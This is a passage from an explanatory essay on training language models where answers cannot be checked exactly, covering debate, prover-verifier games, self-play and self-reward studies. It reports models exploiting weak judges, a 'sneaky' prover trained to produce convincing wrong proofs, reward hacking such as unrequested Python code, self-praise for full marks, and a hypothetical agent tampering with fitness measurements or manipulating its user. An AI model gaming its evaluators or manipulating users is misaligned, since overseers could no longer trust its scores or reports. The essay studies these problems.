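The opponent is an earlier copy of the model, as in AlphaGo Zero, but the target never moves. Chen and colleagues prove that if each round of training works perfectly, the new probability of a response y is

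p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · (p_data(y) / p_old(y))^(1/λ)

where p_data is how often y appears in the examples. Suppose that 80% of the examples admit ignorance and the model does so 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share rises to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77% over four rounds, and it never passes 80%. A response better than any of the examples has a p_data of 0, so the formula gives it a probability of 0. SPIN therefore discourages unusually good responses as well as bad ones.

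In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Two more passes of ordinary training on the examples added less than a point, so the contest got more out of the same data. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how good the model can get. In their experiment, OpenAI's models set that limit rather than people, because other researchers had used those models to generate the dialogues that served as examples.

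In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues also penalised an agent for straying from human behaviour, but their agent had a separate payoff to improve. SPIN has no such payoff, so it can teach a model to write as well as its examples but not better.

### Persuading a judge

A judge can prefer a response that is better than any example, but may know less than the model. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to help with this. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. A judge who would have missed a subtle error may recognise it once the other debater points it out. Debate is close to the use of self-play that Sutskever now favours.

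In debate, each side's score is the judge's final confidence in it, such as 0.7 for one debater and 0.3 for the other. The scores always add up to 1, so debate is effectively a two-player zero-sum game and the minimax guarantee applies. But this guarantees only that a minimax debater does as well as possible in front of this judge. Whether the judge also reaches the right answer depends on whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

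In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. At each turn, the program generated two versions of a speech and played out the rest of the debate after each. It then trained the debater to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side, without using the correct answer in the reward.

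Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody had trained the debaters to improve it. The researchers also trained a "consultant", a model that argued for one answer without an opponent and had the correct side half the time. Training raised how often the judge accepted the consultant's answer from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

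After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' skills also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had learned the weaknesses of one judge.

Refutation mattered little, although it was supposed to be the mechanism that made debate work. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

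| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. The judge was as accurate when each side gave only one speech, with no replies, as it was after longer debates. The judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story, and quotations can make up for that. A judge that can't follow the debaters' reasoning would have a harder time.

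### Does the truth keep winning?

Later studies have had mixed results. In favour of debate, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most convincingly for positions that matched their own beliefs. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it helps only when the model's beliefs are correct.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answers more accurately with debate than with a lone consultant or the answer alone. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four ways to supervise a stronger model, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

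*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used the debates for training. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model based on another model's judgement. Here the judge was weaker than the debaters and didn't change. Training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary RLAIF. A weak judge can score more kinds of task than an answer key can, but it leaves more room for reward hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a similar experiment by another group, in which debate training raised accuracy on mathematics but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

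That study's finding, stated in its title, is a problem for training. Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be a model. If debate mainly helps human judges, it works best in a setting that is impractical for most training.

Debate among judges can also make their verdicts less robust, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found in a system where several models discuss a verdict before giving it. The paper suggests that an agent with a confident style can win the others over with a bad argument, and that an early claim, right or wrong, can shape the whole discussion.

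Debate can keep a model improving for a while without an exact check on its answers. Each debate has a clear winner, but when the judge errs, training rewards the wrong arguments, and stronger debaters are better at finding the judge's errors.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Another way to help a judge is to make the answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, gets the highest reward for correct and convincing solutions when it plays a helpful role, and for wrong but convincing ones when it plays a sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the sneaky prover's latest attempts. The researchers then retrain the prover and repeat the cycle.

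Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that a model trained to be clear to a small model also becomes clearer to people. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, because the same training had made its mistakes subtler and harder for people to catch.

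A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to write clearly, but people struggled to check its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

This method still needs an exact check. A program compared each final answer with an answer key, and both the prover and the verifier learned from the result. So does the game in Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. After a model solves a problem, a critic either points out a real mistake or invents one, and the model has to decide whether to change its answer. An answer key determined who won each round. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4% to 51.7% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Neither game could be used unchanged for essays or advice, which have no answer key.

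### A model's own opinion

Using a separate judge leaves open how to evaluate that judge. Some researchers instead have models assign their own rewards, or use one model's output as the standard for another.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used one model as both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which follows them. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores each of the Solver's answers. The Solver tries to raise the score R, and the Challenger tries to lower the average score V over several answers to the same instruction:

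Solver's reward = R(question, answer)

Challenger's reward = −V(question)

This is close to a zero-sum game, and it seems to need no data. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the Challenger from winning with nonsense, but its instructions still became stranger. One instruction after 500 rounds was to explain how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. Another, after 1,000 rounds, was to give steps for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank.

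Some runs degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most questions with Python code, whether or not anyone had asked for it, because the reward model scored such answers highly. The training reward rose, but scores on the instruction-following test didn't.

The researchers added a quality reward for both sides. A frozen copy of the original model checks each exchange against seven statements, such as that the instruction is clear or that the response addresses the core of the instruction, and gives one point for each it judges true. Because both players can gain from quality, the game is no longer zero-sum. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's responses to the original model's. Ties were possible, so the original model would win only a third of comparisons with itself.

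| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% |
| Self-play from the original model, without the quality reward | 40.1% |
| Self-play from the original model, with the quality reward | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, then self-play without the quality reward | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, then self-play with the quality reward | 43.1% |

Self-play without any instructions from people did about as well as training on existing instructions. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The gain of 2.2 points in the last row came largely from conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. The model got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the Challenger's instructions were tidier than real requests.

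Replacing the first reward model with a better one made the results much more reliable. Kuba and colleagues conclude that where no exact check exists, the quality of the reward model limits how good the trained model can become. The standard therefore still comes from the human preferences used to train the reward model.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer, with no criteria. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the others. Most of the 2,400 prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. Zhong ran the training 60 times, with the same starting model and the prompts in the same order.

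All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one spoke like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to praise its own work and say it deserved full marks. The training didn't directly reward giving high scores, but it still reinforced answers that led the model to give itself a high score.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and few of the prompts had a right answer, which made it especially easy for the models to drift. But the result is what one would expect when nothing external corrects the model. Small random differences in which answers scored well early on change what the model says, and the changed model then does the scoring.

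### Another model's opinion

A second model can correct some of a model's mistakes, because two models rarely make exactly the same ones. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models answer the same question 12 times each. A model earns 1 for every answer that matches the other model's most common answer, and 0 otherwise. This replaces the self-consistency reward, which made models repeat their own mistakes in the experiments by Pu and colleagues.

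The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, after training only on mathematics problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Agreement with its own most common answer | 54.9 | 46.1 |
| Agreement with the other model's most common answer | 58.3 | 47.7 |
| Agreement with the correct answer | 57.9 | 47.1 |

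The models did at least as well learning from each other as from the correct answers, which is strong evidence that models can learn without an exact check. In longer training, a model that learned from its own answers collapsed, while the two that learned from each other stayed stable.

Pairing helped most when the models differed. In the version shown in the table, the two models came from different companies, and one of them saw a reworded version of each problem. Across 12 runs, the less the two models agreed at the end of training, the more they had gained over learning from their own answers.

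Yang and colleagues also give a theory of when this works. Suppose that two models learn at the same speed, and let p_A and p_B be their chances of getting a particular question right at the start. A model that learns from its own answers ends up always right if its chance is above one half, and always wrong if it is below. Two models that learn from each other both end up right if

p_A + p_B > 1

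and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1.

| Starting chances (A, B) | Each learns from itself | They learn from each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 0.6, 0.3 | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 0.3, 0.2 | Both wrong | Both wrong |

In the first row, A's strength leads B to the right answer. In the second row, B's weakness leads A to the wrong answer, although A would have learned the right one alone. If the models share a widespread misconception, they will reinforce it in each other. Models trained on much the same human text probably share many such misconceptions.

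This method also doesn't work directly for writing. A program can count how many of 12 answers equal 42, but 12 essays will all be different, so there is no most common one. Someone would have to decide when two essays count as the same, which would be another judgement of quality.

### Feedback that people design

Designers can also write down what a good result looks like, as Gigaflow's designers did for driving. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for small interactive web applications in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*. People usually know what they want from an application, but the same request can have many good solutions.

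A language model first expands each request. If a vague request leaves open a choice that would strongly affect the score, the model picks a simple, testable default. It then turns the request into a rubric, a list of requirements such as a panel that opens when the user clicks a button. People wrote the principles for making the rubrics, the priorities and the penalties. Another model reads the application's code to judge whether it meets each requirement.

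An application with invalid code earns 0, and one that fails to run earns 0.1. One that runs earns

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements. If the penalties add up to 0.25, the reward is 0.8.

The system also identifies which lines of code probably caused each failure. When an application scores worse than other attempts at the same request, training changes those lines up to three times as strongly as the rest. When it scores better, the faulty lines get no extra credit. The table shows the share of test applications that passed.

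| Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, plus the location of faults | 41.25% |
| Graded reward, always penalising faulty lines | 37.00% |

An all-or-nothing reward, the closest equivalent to a win or loss, taught the model almost nothing because most attempts missed at least one requirement and so earned the same reward. A lone agent facing a hard task has the same problem. The designers solved it by giving partial credit rather than by supplying an equal opponent. The model kept improving even though its evaluator's judgments were matters of opinion, and its scores also rose on a separate benchmark and in several other skills.

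The gains were uneven, and the pass rate for one of six categories, tools, fell from 31.58% to 24.14%. A rubric also covers only what its designers thought to ask for, so an application could satisfy every item and still be unpleasant to use. The first step, which replaces vague wishes with testable ones, makes the task easier to score by making it less open-ended. This may lose little for a web application, but most of what people want from a poem may be impossible to put into a checklist.

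Jin and colleagues use reward engineering without an opponent, but their work is evidence that a model can learn more from detailed, imperfect feedback than from a simple verdict.

### Results from the real world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn from the results of their actions. An agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and activity, and one that teaches a language could learn from exam results. They argue that a model that learns from people's opinions of its answers can't go beyond what those people already know to be good.

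An agent can learn things from such signals that no judge knew. If an odd training plan works better than the standard one, the measurements will show it. But these signals cover only part of what people care about, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback adjust how the agent combines them. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns in brain-like ways, replied that this leaves the main problem unsolved. An agent that maximises measurements and user satisfaction could do so by tampering with the measurements or manipulating the user. Suppose a fitness agent's reward is the number of steps its user's tracker records. It could increase its reward by suggesting that the user attach the tracker to a dog. The user would notice and could complain, which is how Silver and Sutton's correction should work.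 That correction fails if the agent has found a way to keep the user happy regardless, and a more capable agent would have more ways to do that.

Byrnes questions whether winning by this measure would match what people want, not whether agents can learn from experience. The proposal gives a direction more than a method for making the two match. Real-world results also arrive slowly. An agent can play thousands of games of Go while one student prepares for one exam.

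### Learning from tasks that are hard to verify

The best-known evidence that a model can do excellent work without an exact check came in July 2025, when an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown explain that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. Wei says that reinforcement learning had mostly focused on rewards that a program could verify, and that the first sign of success was progress on tasks that are hard to verify.

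The team avoided methods that would work only for mathematics. The model's reasoning took on the order of 100 minutes, compared with a fraction of a minute for earlier models, and several agents worked in parallel. On the sixth problem, the model reported that it had no answer instead of making up a proof. OpenAI hired former medallists to grade the proofs. Three of them marked each one, and they agreed every time.

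The researchers did not say what rewarded the model during training. The reward may have come from a model that graded proofs, a rubric, people's opinions or some mixture, and problems with known answers may also have been used. They also did not say whether copies of the model competed or set each other problems. The result shows that a system can reach a very high standard where no program checks the work, but it isn't evidence for self-play in particular.

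It is also weaker evidence about essays and advice than about mathematics. A proof in ordinary language is hard for a program to check, but it is either valid or not, and experts who read it carefully nearly always agree on which, so their opinion works almost like a rule. Editors would often disagree about the same essay, as would advisers about the same client, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn partly from their tastes.
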